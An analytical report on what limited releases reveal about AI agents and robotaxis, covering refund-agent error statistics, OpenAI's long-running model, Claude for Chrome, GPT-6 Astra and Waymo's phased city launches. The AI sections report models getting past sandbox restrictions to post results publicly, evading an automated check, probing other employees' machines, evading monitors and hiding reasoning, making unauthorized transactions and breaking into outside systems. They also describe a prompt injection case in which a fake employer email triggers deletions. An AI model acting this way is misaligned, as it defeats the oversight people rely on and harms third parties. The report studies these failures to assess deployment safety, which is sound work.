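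The risk of a wrong payment is then at most the sum of two chances. One is the chance that the agent makes a wrong decision, which the company can estimate from drafts. The other is the chance that the agent decides correctly but the payment still goes wrong, for example because the system times out and the agent pays again.

Suppose the retailer audits 10,000 drafts for refunds of up to £50 and finds four wrong. By the same 95% standard as the 3/*n* rule, the true error rate is below about nine in 10,000. This estimate depends on auditing the drafts, because counting only those that employees happened to correct would miss some errors. If the agent then pays 10,000 such refunds by itself, wrong decisions should cost about £200, or about £450 at the upper bound, which the retailer may well find acceptable. The drafts provide no evidence about double payments, but testers can deliberately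 create timeouts during shadow evaluation and see what the agent does.

Success with few permissions is the best evidence for granting more when the new permission lets the agent carry out a decision that it was already making and the company was already recording. GitHub separates the agent from the program that makes the changes, so the agent submits much the same request before and after the company turns off staged mode. Relying on that evidence is also safer if somebody still checks the work later. GitLab (2026) describes approval rules that decide who must sign off a code change before it joins the main project, whether a person or an agent proposed it. Under such a rule, an agent that no longer asks before editing a file still can't put a bad edit into the product by itself.

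Companies can also widen an agent's permissions one tool at a time. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* lets the owner of a group set each tool to "always allow", "always ask" or "always deny". If the retailer changes the setting for one tool and something goes wrong, that change is an obvious possible cause. But the size of each step depends on the tool. A tool that adds a note to a customer's record does only that, whereas a tool that runs any command on a server can do almost everything the server allows.

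Widening an agent's permissions too slowly also wastes employees' time on approving work that was fine. Anthropic argues that its models can handle more independence than people give them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the tasks and the product also changed over those months, so the figures don't show how the same agent would have performed if people had only intervened less.

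Most of this general experience with agents also comes from reversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions on Anthropic's public API, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Those roughly 8,000 actions were spread over many agents and jobs. To decide whether an agent should be allowed to pay a stranger, the retailer would have to rely mainly on its own record.

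Even a careful audit of drafts can't predict how thieves will respond once the agent can pay on its own. While an employee read every draft, a thief had to fool both the agent and the employee, so probably few of the 10,000 audited drafts answered complaints written to trick the agent.

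## What have limited releases of AI agents revealed?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given new agents to a small group first and published some of what happened. OpenAI let some of its staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods, withdrew it when it misbehaved, and brought it back with new safeguards. Anthropic gave a browser agent to 1,000 subscribers, then to everyone on one plan, and later to all paying customers. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, in stages based on how much it trusted each customer. Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and each had a product to release.

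### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that had earlier disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some OpenAI staff used the model under monitoring, but the company doesn't say how many people used it or how many tasks they gave it. The model worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep its actions away from outside systems. Separate controls checked individual actions, blocked forbidden ones and asked the user to approve sensitive ones.

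Earlier models usually stopped at a barrier and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. One of its tasks came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which ask for results on GitHub. It spent about an hour getting past the sandbox's restrictions and then posted its work publicly. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When an automated check blocked its first attempt, the model evaded the check and disclosed this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

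OpenAI attributes the problem to controls that judged one action at a time, even though a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved. The retailer's refund agent could likewise stay within a £50 limit per refund while paying one customer £50 ten times.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better, because it had found that its models grew worse at this over long runs.
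- It built a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the work continue after a false alarm.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the internal network without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on one machine. The risk may well have been minor, but the command failed because it happened to time out, not because a safeguard blocked it.

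The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds. As OpenAI notes, the model doesn't always repeat an action when given the same task again, partly because its behaviour is random and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. If it misbehaves in one run out of five, replaying ten such tasks once produces, on average, about two failures for the monitor to catch. OpenAI also already knew about these failures when it built the safeguards, and it doesn't say whether it kept any aside for a fresh test, as Lonkar's rule would require.

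OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported that it had observed no serious circumvention since. Nobody outside the company can judge how strong this evidence is, because OpenAI doesn't say how many runs took place in those weeks. By the 3/*n* rule, after 300 clean sessions the rate of serious circumvention could still be as high as one in 100, and after 30,000 it could be as high as one in 10,000. Sessions also accumulate slowly when a model works for days at a time. If 50 people ran two-day sessions back to back, they would need 12 days to reach 300.

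### Did the experience support iterative deployment?

OpenAI concludes that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", meaning releasing a model in steps and learning from each one. This is a reasonable conclusion. The limited release exposed real failures that earlier evaluations had missed, and the company could stop because only a few people depended on the model. The failures also led to specific repairs. A company that had gone straight from its evaluations to full release would have exposed many more users to the same behaviour.

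But OpenAI's two main examples don't seem to come from staff using the model for their ordinary work. The company says that the public posting happened "during an internal evaluation", and the private solutions were stored in an evaluation's back end. OpenAI was testing what the model could do and discovered how it behaved along the way. A longer and more closely watched test, before any employee had access, might have found the same things. The milder failures, such as the wandering through other people's machines, look more like things that happen in everyday engineering work, and a test for those would be harder to think of in advance. So the episode is good evidence for watching long runs from start to finish, but it is less clear that OpenAI had to release the model to staff before doing so.

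The pause also came too late to contain one of the failures. OpenAI quickly closed the public posting, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The leak did little harm because it revealed only a trick for training small models, but a customer list would have spread the same way, however few employees had access to the agent.

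The failures that OpenAI describes were also easy to see once somebody looked. One was on a public website, and in the other the model announced what it was doing. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how well a limited release finds an agent's less obvious mistakes. After redeployment, the company was relying on its monitor to notice any further circumvention, so the report would probably have left out any that the monitor missed.

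### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025 Anthropic began testing a browser extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a first stage limited to 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan. The company wanted trusted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive.

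Users chose which sites Claude could enter. It asked them before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data, although they could switch to an experimental mode that let it work more independently. Anthropic blocked financial, adult and pirated-content sites altogether. The company had also begun testing classifiers, programs that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data.

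The main worry was prompt injection. In one test before the pilot, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without checking with the user. Across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic ran all these tests in the independent mode, so they measured the agent without a person approving its actions.

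Anthropic said it wanted to consider more kinds of attack and bring the percentages much closer to zero before widening access. The table shows what it reported at each stage.

| Stage | Who had access | Test | Successful attacks with current safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker with 100 attempts in each environment | 1.4% (Opus 4.5) |
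| 2026 | All paid plans | Stronger attacks by professional testers | 0% (Opus 5), 0.3% (Fable 5) |

In November Anthropic cited its progress against prompt injection as a reason for opening the extension to all Max subscribers. Most of that progress came from the safeguards around the model. The improved safeguards cut the automated attacker's success rate from 10.7% to 2.0% against the older Sonnet 4, and from 7.6% to 1.4% against the new Opus 4.5. Anthropic added that even a 1% success rate was a "meaningful risk".

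Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* also gives better defences as the reason for the next step. By then, no attack in the original evaluation worked against the newest models, even without the extra safeguards, so Anthropic replaced the evaluation with a harder one. It also ran the harder evaluation on the old product, Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of November 2025. Of the attacks that reached it, 16.7% succeeded, about twelve times the rate Anthropic had reported when it widened access.

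The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic had changed its grading method and the model's reasoning settings in the meantime. But the gap is large, and the safeguards account for much of it. In November they had cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. They cut the success rate of the stronger attacks only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The safeguards seem to have worked well on the kinds of attack Anthropic already knew and hardly at all on others. Every Max subscriber therefore got a product that was probably much easier to attack than the test suggested. Today's zeros could be misleading for the same reason, since Anthropic adds each successful attack to a library it uses to train later models and safeguards.

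None of Anthropic's three announcements gives the number of attacks that real users encountered, or how many of them worked. A pilot of this size could hardly have measured the success rate anyway. If each of the 1,000 users had sent Claude to 50 pages a day for 30 days, and one page in 100,000 had contained an attack, the pilot would have included 15 attacks in 1.5 million pages. The chance that none of them would have worked is 17% at a success rate of 11.2%, and 81% at a success rate of 1.4%. Anthropic was right to take the rate from its tests, in which an automated attacker made between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts for each published figure.

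A pilot is more useful for finding attacks that nobody has thought of. Anthropic lists real-world monitoring as one source of its attack library, so the early users may have contributed some of the attacks, but it doesn't say how many or which. Those details would be the best evidence that the pilot was worth running.

The 2026 release changed Claude's permissions as well as the number of users. Claude can now act without asking each time, while a classifier compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude now asks for permission before it opens a financial site, whereas the pilot blocked such sites completely. The pilot therefore had almost no exposure to attacks on a bank's pages, however carefully Anthropic monitored it. The company still advises against using the extension to manage finances.

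### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

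OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to its own staff first. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass new alignment evaluations before any internal use, and OpenAI then restricted its deployment for a period before letting more employees use it as a coding agent. A monitor covered every run in which the model used tools and alerted people who could stop the work. OpenAI adopted these rules partly because its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. It based its monitoring for customers on the internal version, so some of what it learned from staff use reached the public product.

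OpenAI also simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks and compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was close to a canary in shadow mode, with the old version as the control. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated programs broader permissions than they needed. OpenAI warns that the result is better evidence about internal use than about use by customers, whose tasks are different. Even so, the simulation had a sample size and a comparison, which the company's July report on the long-running model lacked.

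OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organizations in its Daybreak Access programme, and said that ChatGPT's paying customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). It handled access for advanced hacking work separately. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the model's full abilities. Daybreak Blue, a tier for OpenAI's approved security defenders, was to come next. When GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's newest model, SecurityBrief Asia reported that customers joining Daybreak had to prove their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and restrictions on use, and make legal declarations.

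These stages mainly limited harm. OpenAI picked the first users because it trusted them, so their good behaviour would be weak evidence of how everyone else would behave, and a gap of a few days is too short for most delayed failures to appear. OpenAI cited its new safeguards and its tests of them to explain why Astra was safe to release, before the outside stages had produced any results. It also left some of the later widening to its customers, describing administrator controls that let a company start with only approved websites and applications and then expand.

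By November the general model no longer went through the same sequence. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became available to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to developers all on 17 November. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, wrote that early testers had complained of unproductive loops, tasks that the models ended too soon and confusing answers. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, those reviewers' complaints, and any praise, were about versions that differed from the released models.

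Access to the strongest hacking abilities is still narrow. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes a version of Astra trained for authorized security research. OpenAI released it first to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for approved offensive testing, and plans to open it to the rest of that tier within weeks. In OpenAI's own graded runs without the deployment safety instructions, the model acted outside its permitted limits 0.07% of the time, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

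### What developers have reason to publish

An account of a fault found early and repaired reflects well on a company, because it shows that somebody was watching and that the staged release worked. Companies have less reason to write about a limited release that found nothing, which would be dull, or one that missed a serious fault, which would be embarrassing. Suppose 20 companies each begin a limited release of an agent with a serious fault, and half of them find it in time. If all ten of those publish an account and only two of the others do, a reader will see 10 successes in 12 cases, or 83%, when the true rate is 50%. Neither figure includes faults that nobody noticed.

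Companies publish embarrassing failures when the public already knows about them. Users had complained for weeks before Anthropic explained the decline of Claude Code, and anyone could see GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI's long-running model had left its mistake on a public website, where other people's entries cited it. OpenAI may well have reported that mistake anyway, and it also reported a second failure that nobody outside the company would have known about. But these cases can't show how often companies report failures they could have kept private.

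It is also easier for companies to be frank about a product they have replaced. Anthropic published the 16.7% figure when it could report 0% for a newer model on the same test. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, had attacked forbidden targets in 55.4% of some deliberately difficult hacking tests. It disclosed this in the launch document for a model that made no such attacks. Neither test existed when the older product came out, which may innocently explain the timing. Customers still learn how weak a version was after the company has something better to sell them.

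Companies publish rates more often than numbers of runs. Both companies gave sample sizes for some of their tests in their release announcements, but OpenAI's report on its long-running model and Anthropic's posts on its extension don't include the number of tasks run in live use. A company may consider its usage figures commercially sensitive, and a small number would make a clean record look unimpressive. Withholding the exact description of an attack that still works is justified because it would help other attackers, but publishing the number of attacks that users encountered would not help them. Microsoft's paper on Gandalf shows that a company can publish such figures, including the number of bad releases that its system approved.

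OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. This matters for the staged release because the monitors that stop unauthorized work check the model's reasoning as well as its actions. If Astra leaves fewer traces, a month without alarms is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would be for Sol.

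Six days after the launch, OpenAI also added a caution to the system card about the hacking tests in which Astra had made no attacks. It wrote that this result did not establish that the model would respect every limit in real use, because the test covered only two planted targets. According to the same card, Astra went against the spirit of a restriction in 19% of one set of low-stakes workplace tests, compared with 64% for Sol. In another set, under customers' default approval rules, Astra made unauthorized transactions 4.3% of the time. OpenAI had designed those tasks to be difficult, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. A retailer that wants an agent to pay refunds would need to know how much lower, and could find out only by measuring the rate in a live release.

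## What do employee-only and later phases show for robotaxis?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, usually lets its own staff ride before the public when it opens a new city. This employee-only phase can expose frequent faults, such as a pickup point where the car blocks a bus lane, while few people depend on the service. It can't show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, because that takes hundreds of millions of miles and an employee phase may supply only tens of thousands. The evidence for opening a city to the public therefore comes mostly from miles driven in other cities and from tests without passengers.

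### From a specialist at the wheel to open service

Waymo first maps a city and practises driving there with a trained specialist in the driver's seat. It then carries employees without the specialist, later invites some members of the public, and finally opens the app to everyone.

Waymo began driverless rides for employees in Austin in March 2024, across 43 square miles, according to The Washington Times (2024). By autumn 2025 it was offering rides there to the public. By February 2026 it was inviting riders in Dallas. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* announced the first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on the same day. The company chose them from tens of thousands of people who had downloaded its app, and planned to open the service to everyone later in the year.

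Waymo began its employee-only phase in Denver in July 2026 and expected to admit the public "later this year". It wouldn't tell The Colorado Sun how many employees it has in the city. Quartz reported that employee rides were also starting in Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, though The Colorado Sun described those as coming soon.

Waymo runs similar phases when it adds a type of road or a vehicle. Its cars had carried passengers in San Francisco for years before they took the public onto freeways. According to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*, employees and their guests rode on freeways for more than a year before the public did. On 12 November 2025 Waymo opened freeway trips to selected riders in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. When it began testing its driving system in a new Hyundai model in 2026, it put a specialist back in the car.

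Waymo is changing several things at once in Denver. Riders there will be among the first to use the Ojai, a new vehicle with Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the company designed for snowier roads than those in its existing cities. If the cars brake too often in Denver, the cause could be the city, the vehicle or the software.

Other developers also begin with employees, sometimes those of a partner company. Nuro makes the driving system for a robotaxi service it plans with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service* reports that Nuro began road tests with safety drivers in December 2025, and that selected Uber employees started trying the service through the Uber app in April 2026.

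### What each phase can reveal

A specialist at the wheel can take over before a mistake by the car becomes a crash. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, describes how developers analyse these takeovers to work out what the car would have done if nobody had stepped in. Like the retailer's log of corrected refund drafts, the resulting record covers only the mistakes that someone noticed, but engineers can simulate the next few seconds of traffic more easily than a customer's reaction to a refund.

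Removing the specialist tests whether the car can finish its trips. A car that can't handle a situation now has to stop somewhere safe, ask a remote assistant for advice, or wait in the road until someone fetches it. The phase also tests the local teams that Waymo sets up in each city. If an employee's car gets stuck in Denver, for example, Waymo will see how quickly the team there responds.

In the employee-only phase, the passengers work for the company, but the cyclists, delivery drivers and people crossing against the lights are members of the public who don't know who is riding. A mile with an employee is therefore about as useful for judging the driving as a mile with a customer on the same street at the same hour.

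The streets and hours in an employee phase may differ from those in later public service, though. Waymo's Denver service covers only selected neighbourhoods, and its staff there may ride mostly to and from work. Employees are probably also unusually good passengers, because they know where to stand, how to close the door and whom to tell if the car does something odd. An employee phase is therefore weak evidence about passengers who fall asleep, start a fight or leave a door open in traffic.

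Invited riders bring their own destinations and habits, but they are still people who wanted a robotaxi enough to download the app, and Waymo controls how many it admits. Opening to everyone adds volume, and some faults appear only with volume, such as when many cars try to pick up passengers outside one stadium. Quartz reported that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in service in the United States in May 2026 and was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of the year.

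### What California requires before each stage

Two California agencies control the stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive themselves on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers.

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out three steps:

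1. The company tests with a safety driver. For an ordinary car it must complete 50,000 autonomous miles before it can apply to remove the driver.
2. It tests without a driver for another 50,000 miles.
3. It applies for deployment, which permits commercial use.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the testing rules, requires the company to drive the first 50,000 miles throughout the car's operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and times in which the car is approved to drive. Before any public testing, the company must test the car under controlled conditions that imitate each domain as closely as practicable. Slow vehicles need 10,000 miles at each stage, and heavy trucks need 500,000.

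None of these steps requires an employee-only phase. The rules define testing as driving by the manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees, but that definition concerns who operates the car. Members of the public may ride in a test vehicle as long as nobody pays. Waymo chooses to carry its own staff first and could shorten or drop that phase without breaking this rule.

The CPUC has a separate sequence for passenger service, which its staff summarized when they approved a request from Waymo on 14 August (CPUC, 2026). A company carries passengers free in a pilot and may charge them in deployment. A company new to these programmes must attest to 30 days of driving on California's roads before it carries passengers.

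The two agencies seem to be diverging on what a company must show when it widens an approved service. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the DMV requires a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, including the days the cars run. Each modification requires further mileage and safety documents. For example, the maker of an ordinary car must complete at least 25,000 more autonomous miles before changing the parameters of a driverless testing permit. This resembles Lonkar's rule that a changed agent needs a new test.

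The CPUC asked companies and local governments whether a wider domain should also require a new 30-day attestation. Los Angeles's transport department wanted one for some changes, such as adding freeways. Waymo argued against this, saying that the requirement was meant to give a fleet experience before it carries passengers and that a company already carrying them has that experience. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal that one commissioner issued on 4 September, would not require a new attestation, in line with Waymo's argument. The CPUC could not vote on it before 8 October. Driverless companies that charge fares would still have to update their passenger safety plan and get the CPUC's approval for a wider domain.

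Waymo's argument is reasonable for a few more streets of the same kind. It is weaker for freeways, where a car can't handle a confusing situation by stopping. Waymo evidently agreed, since it waited more than a year after employees began riding on freeways before letting the public do so. Los Angeles was asking California to require something close to what Waymo had done voluntarily.

According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department may also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions. This lets it partially roll back a service when withdrawing the whole permit might seem too drastic. If the DMV suspends a company's permit, the company's CPUC authority lapses automatically.

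### The miles needed to measure deaths

Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The calculation uses the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule and a US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

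That calculation assumes nobody dies, which is the easier case. If the cars' death rate equalled the human rate, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer because deaths would be rarer.

Assessing the rate of less serious events takes far fewer miles. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without either would be enough. The table applies the 3/*n* rule to some longer and shorter records. The two employee phases are invented, since Waymo doesn't say how many of its Denver staff ride or how far.

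| Record without a single event of some kind | Miles | Highest rate still plausible, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 employees, two 4-mile rides a day for 60 days | 14,400 | 20,800 |
| California's minimum for each testing stage | 50,000 | 6,000 |
| 300 employees, same rides | 144,000 | 2,080 |
| 100 cars driving day and night for 60 days | 3.6 million | 83 |
| Everything Waymo had driven without a driver by March 2026 | 220.6 million | 1.4 |

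Neither employee phase covers nearly enough miles to test the cars against even the human rate of 190 crashes per 100 million miles. If the cars crashed ten times as often as human drivers, the 30 employees would still have about a 76% chance of finishing their 60 days without a reported crash, and the 300 employees about a 6% chance. The larger phase would therefore probably reveal a driving system that bad, but the smaller one probably wouldn't. Waymo could add miles by sending empty cars round the city, as in the fourth row, which would help measure the crash rate but do little to measure the death rate.

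California's threshold of 50,000 test miles per stage is also small, at about one 5,500th of the distance Kalra and Paddock say is needed to establish a death rate. Sidley notes that California kept the requirement despite this RAND finding, and that no other state makes a number of test miles a condition of its permits. The threshold makes more sense as a minimum amount of exposure to ordinary streets. The DMV also asks companies to report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck in traffic, which happen much more often than crashes. A car that gets stuck once every 5,000 miles would do so about ten times in one stage.

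An employee phase is also good at finding fairly frequent faults. The 30 employees would take 3,600 rides, so a fault that spoils one ride in 1,000 has a 97% chance of appearing at least once. A wrongly mapped turn or a pickup point on the wrong side of a fence would probably show up within days.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says it may not be possible to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many of them are on the road. At a million rides a week and an assumed five miles a ride, Waymo would take about 55 weeks to cover 275 million miles, with the public riding throughout.

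### The evidence that isn't rides

A company opening its tenth city already has evidence from the earlier ones. Waymo's cars had driven over 200 million miles without a human driver when Waymo invited its first Dallas riders. An employee phase there adds almost nothing to that total, but the company can use it to check whether the earlier record applies in the new city, by looking for local differences such as unfamiliar signals or junctions.

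Waymo reports that across 127 million of those miles, its cars had ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers, and twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In July, The Colorado Sun reported the company's estimate that its cars had driven 220.6 million driverless miles by March 2026, with "up to 94%" fewer crashes than human-driven cars in the cities where it operates. "Up to" means that 94% is the largest of several reductions.

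Both sets of figures come from Waymo, and its Dallas announcement doesn't explain how it chose the human drivers for the comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 98 reported injuries in 127 million miles, so a tenfold difference in ordinary injuries would be unlikely to arise by chance. Serious crashes are rarer, so estimates of their reduction are less precise. If human drivers would have had 30 over that distance and Waymo's cars had three, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 3 to about 50 times, allowing only for chance, and even the low end would be a big improvement.

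The total mileage is still too small to show that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving one of the cars, 220.6 million miles would put the upper bound at about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate of 1.09.

The choice of human drivers for comparison matters more than the arithmetic. Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile. Without motorcycles the human rate would be lower, and a robotaxi would need more miles to match it. A car that stays on city streets should be compared with people driving on those streets, and its record there is weak evidence of safety on freeways. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that a United Nations regulation and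 an EU regulation both measure automated cars against human driving, but only the EU one ties the comparison to the car's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in.

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and its counts are a partial check on them. The Colorado Sun reports an average of about 120 crashes a month involving automated driving systems in the first four months of 2026, up from 85 in 2025. The count covers all operators and isn't adjusted for mileage, so the crash rate per mile fell if the fleets drove over 41% more miles a month.

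Crash rates and test miles feed into a broader judgment about whether a system poses an unreasonable risk. Waymo's published release criteria are titled *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, and both European regulations define safety in those terms. California's DMV grants a deployment permit only if testing has satisfied it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, as Covington points out. The department therefore has a good deal of discretion, and a company can't tell in advance exactly what would be enough.

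California wants companies to argue from a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car doesn't pose such a risk. It has 14 required parts, including cybersecurity, remote assistance, maintenance and plans for after a crash. In the part on testing, a company may describe how it covers known and unknown dangerous situations. Road miles alone can't cover them, since the situations that matter may not arise in 50,000 miles or in 50 million. Engineers can create some of them on a closed course, for example by pushing a dummy into the road, and then vary the speed, angle and light thousands of times in simulation.

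Waymo also prepared its new system for winter in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York before bringing it to Denver. If the employee phase runs only from July to early autumn, tests in Michigan snow will be better evidence about a Denver January than any of the employees' rides. But whether Waymo uses a closed course, a simulation or a trip to Michigan, someone has to think of a situation before testing for it. Simulations also depend on their designers' assumptions about how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

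### Failures in cities that were already open

Quartz reports that several cars in Waymo's growing fleet drove onto flooded roads. It also reports that a group of Waymo cars in San Francisco sat in gridlock over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026 until their batteries ran out.

An employee-only phase could have revealed the flooding fault, but only by luck. Suppose a city has flooded streets three days a year. A 60-day phase has about a 39% chance of including at least one of those days, and an employee would also have to request a ride through a flooded area. Repeating the phase in ten cities would help because the cars run similar software, so how they handle a flood in Houston is some evidence of how they would handle one in Orlando. Testing on a flooded track would be quicker and wouldn't depend on the weather.

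The July gridlock would have been much harder to find. San Francisco had been open to the public for years, so the cars there had passed every phase. The failure occurs only with holiday traffic and a large number of robotaxis in the same area, and thirty employees can't produce either, however long they ride. The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply because it assumes a constant rate, while the chance of this fault per mile is close to zero with a small fleet and rises as the fleet grows.

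Remote assistance can fail in the same way. Suppose a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights, and each car asks for advice at ten dark junctions an hour. If a request takes two minutes, 20 remote assistants can handle 600 an hour. A fleet of 40 cars sends 400, so nobody notices a problem. A fleet of 1,000 sends 10,000, and most of the cars are left waiting in the junctions. The operator would find this weakness before a power cut if it tested the same 20 people on a normal day with 1,000 requests an hour, the number that 100 cars would send during the power cut.

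A fault can also go undetected because of the time of year. Denver's employee phase started in July, when the school buses were parked. If the cars tended to illegally pass school buses that had stopped to let children off, the summer's record would be clean no matter how many miles they covered. Even in September the fault could go unrecorded, because a passenger reading her email may not see it and the car would record an ordinary trip. The bus driver and the parents would notice, but they are outside the car. One group of outsiders, the police, has had a formal way to report such behaviour in California since 1 July 2026. Officers can issue a notice to the manufacturer when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, or 24 if the officer judged the behaviour dangerous.

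A robotaxi service can win approval and still be stopped soon afterwards, as happened to Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC authorized Cruise and Waymo to continue their services. By the end of that year Cruise had effectively shut down, The Washington Times reported, after a series of collisions led California's regulators to take away its licence.

Small phases are especially bad at showing what a car does after a collision, because they rarely contain one. Human drivers have a reported crash about once in 526,000 miles. At that rate, 144,000 employee miles would contain no crash about three times out of four. A safer car would crash even less often, so its test miles would show even less about how it behaves when someone is lying in front of it or underneath it. Developers have to test this behavior on a closed course with dummies, including cases in which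 another vehicle causes the accident.

RAND warned in a 2016 article that public backlash over a crash might stop the industry, but also that holding the cars back until they were perfect might lead to more deaths, because cars improve faster on the road. For Waymo, the risk of backlash grows with every city it opens in. News of a serious failure in Denver would reach the other cities within hours, even if the fault itself did not, and Waymo could lose permits in places where its cars had worked properly.

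## Is employee-only use of an agent comparable to employee-only robotaxi rides?

An employee-only phase limits who uses the system, but developers learn much less from it with an agent than with a robotaxi. A Waymo employee in Denver chooses a destination, and nearly everything else the car has to handle comes from the streets. An employee using an agent chooses the task, supplies the files and accounts, decides what the agent may do without asking, and judges the result. Replacing employees with customers can therefore change the agent's work a great deal, while the car's work stays much the same.

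An employee-only phase doesn't protect people who aren't users, whether the product is a robotaxi or an agent. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computer systems of several organizations that had no part in the tests.

### Seven points of comparison

| | Employee-only robotaxi rides | Employee-only use of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | Miles on public roads | Tasks, from a one-minute refund to days of programming |
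| Visibility of failure | A crash leaves damage and often witnesses, though lesser mistakes may go unrecorded | Often visible only in the agent's log |
| Human benchmark | Reported crashes and deaths per mile | Usually none, unless the company has audited its own staff on the same job |
| Fixed or changing version | The developer updates the software, and California makes it amend its permit for certain changes | The model, instructions or tools can change daily, and staff may use a build that customers never get |
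| Boundary of the approved domain | Places, roads, weather and hours | Tools and permissions, which may not match what the agent can reach |
| Duty to report incidents | Certain crashes within five days, whoever is riding | Few duties, mostly for very severe incidents |
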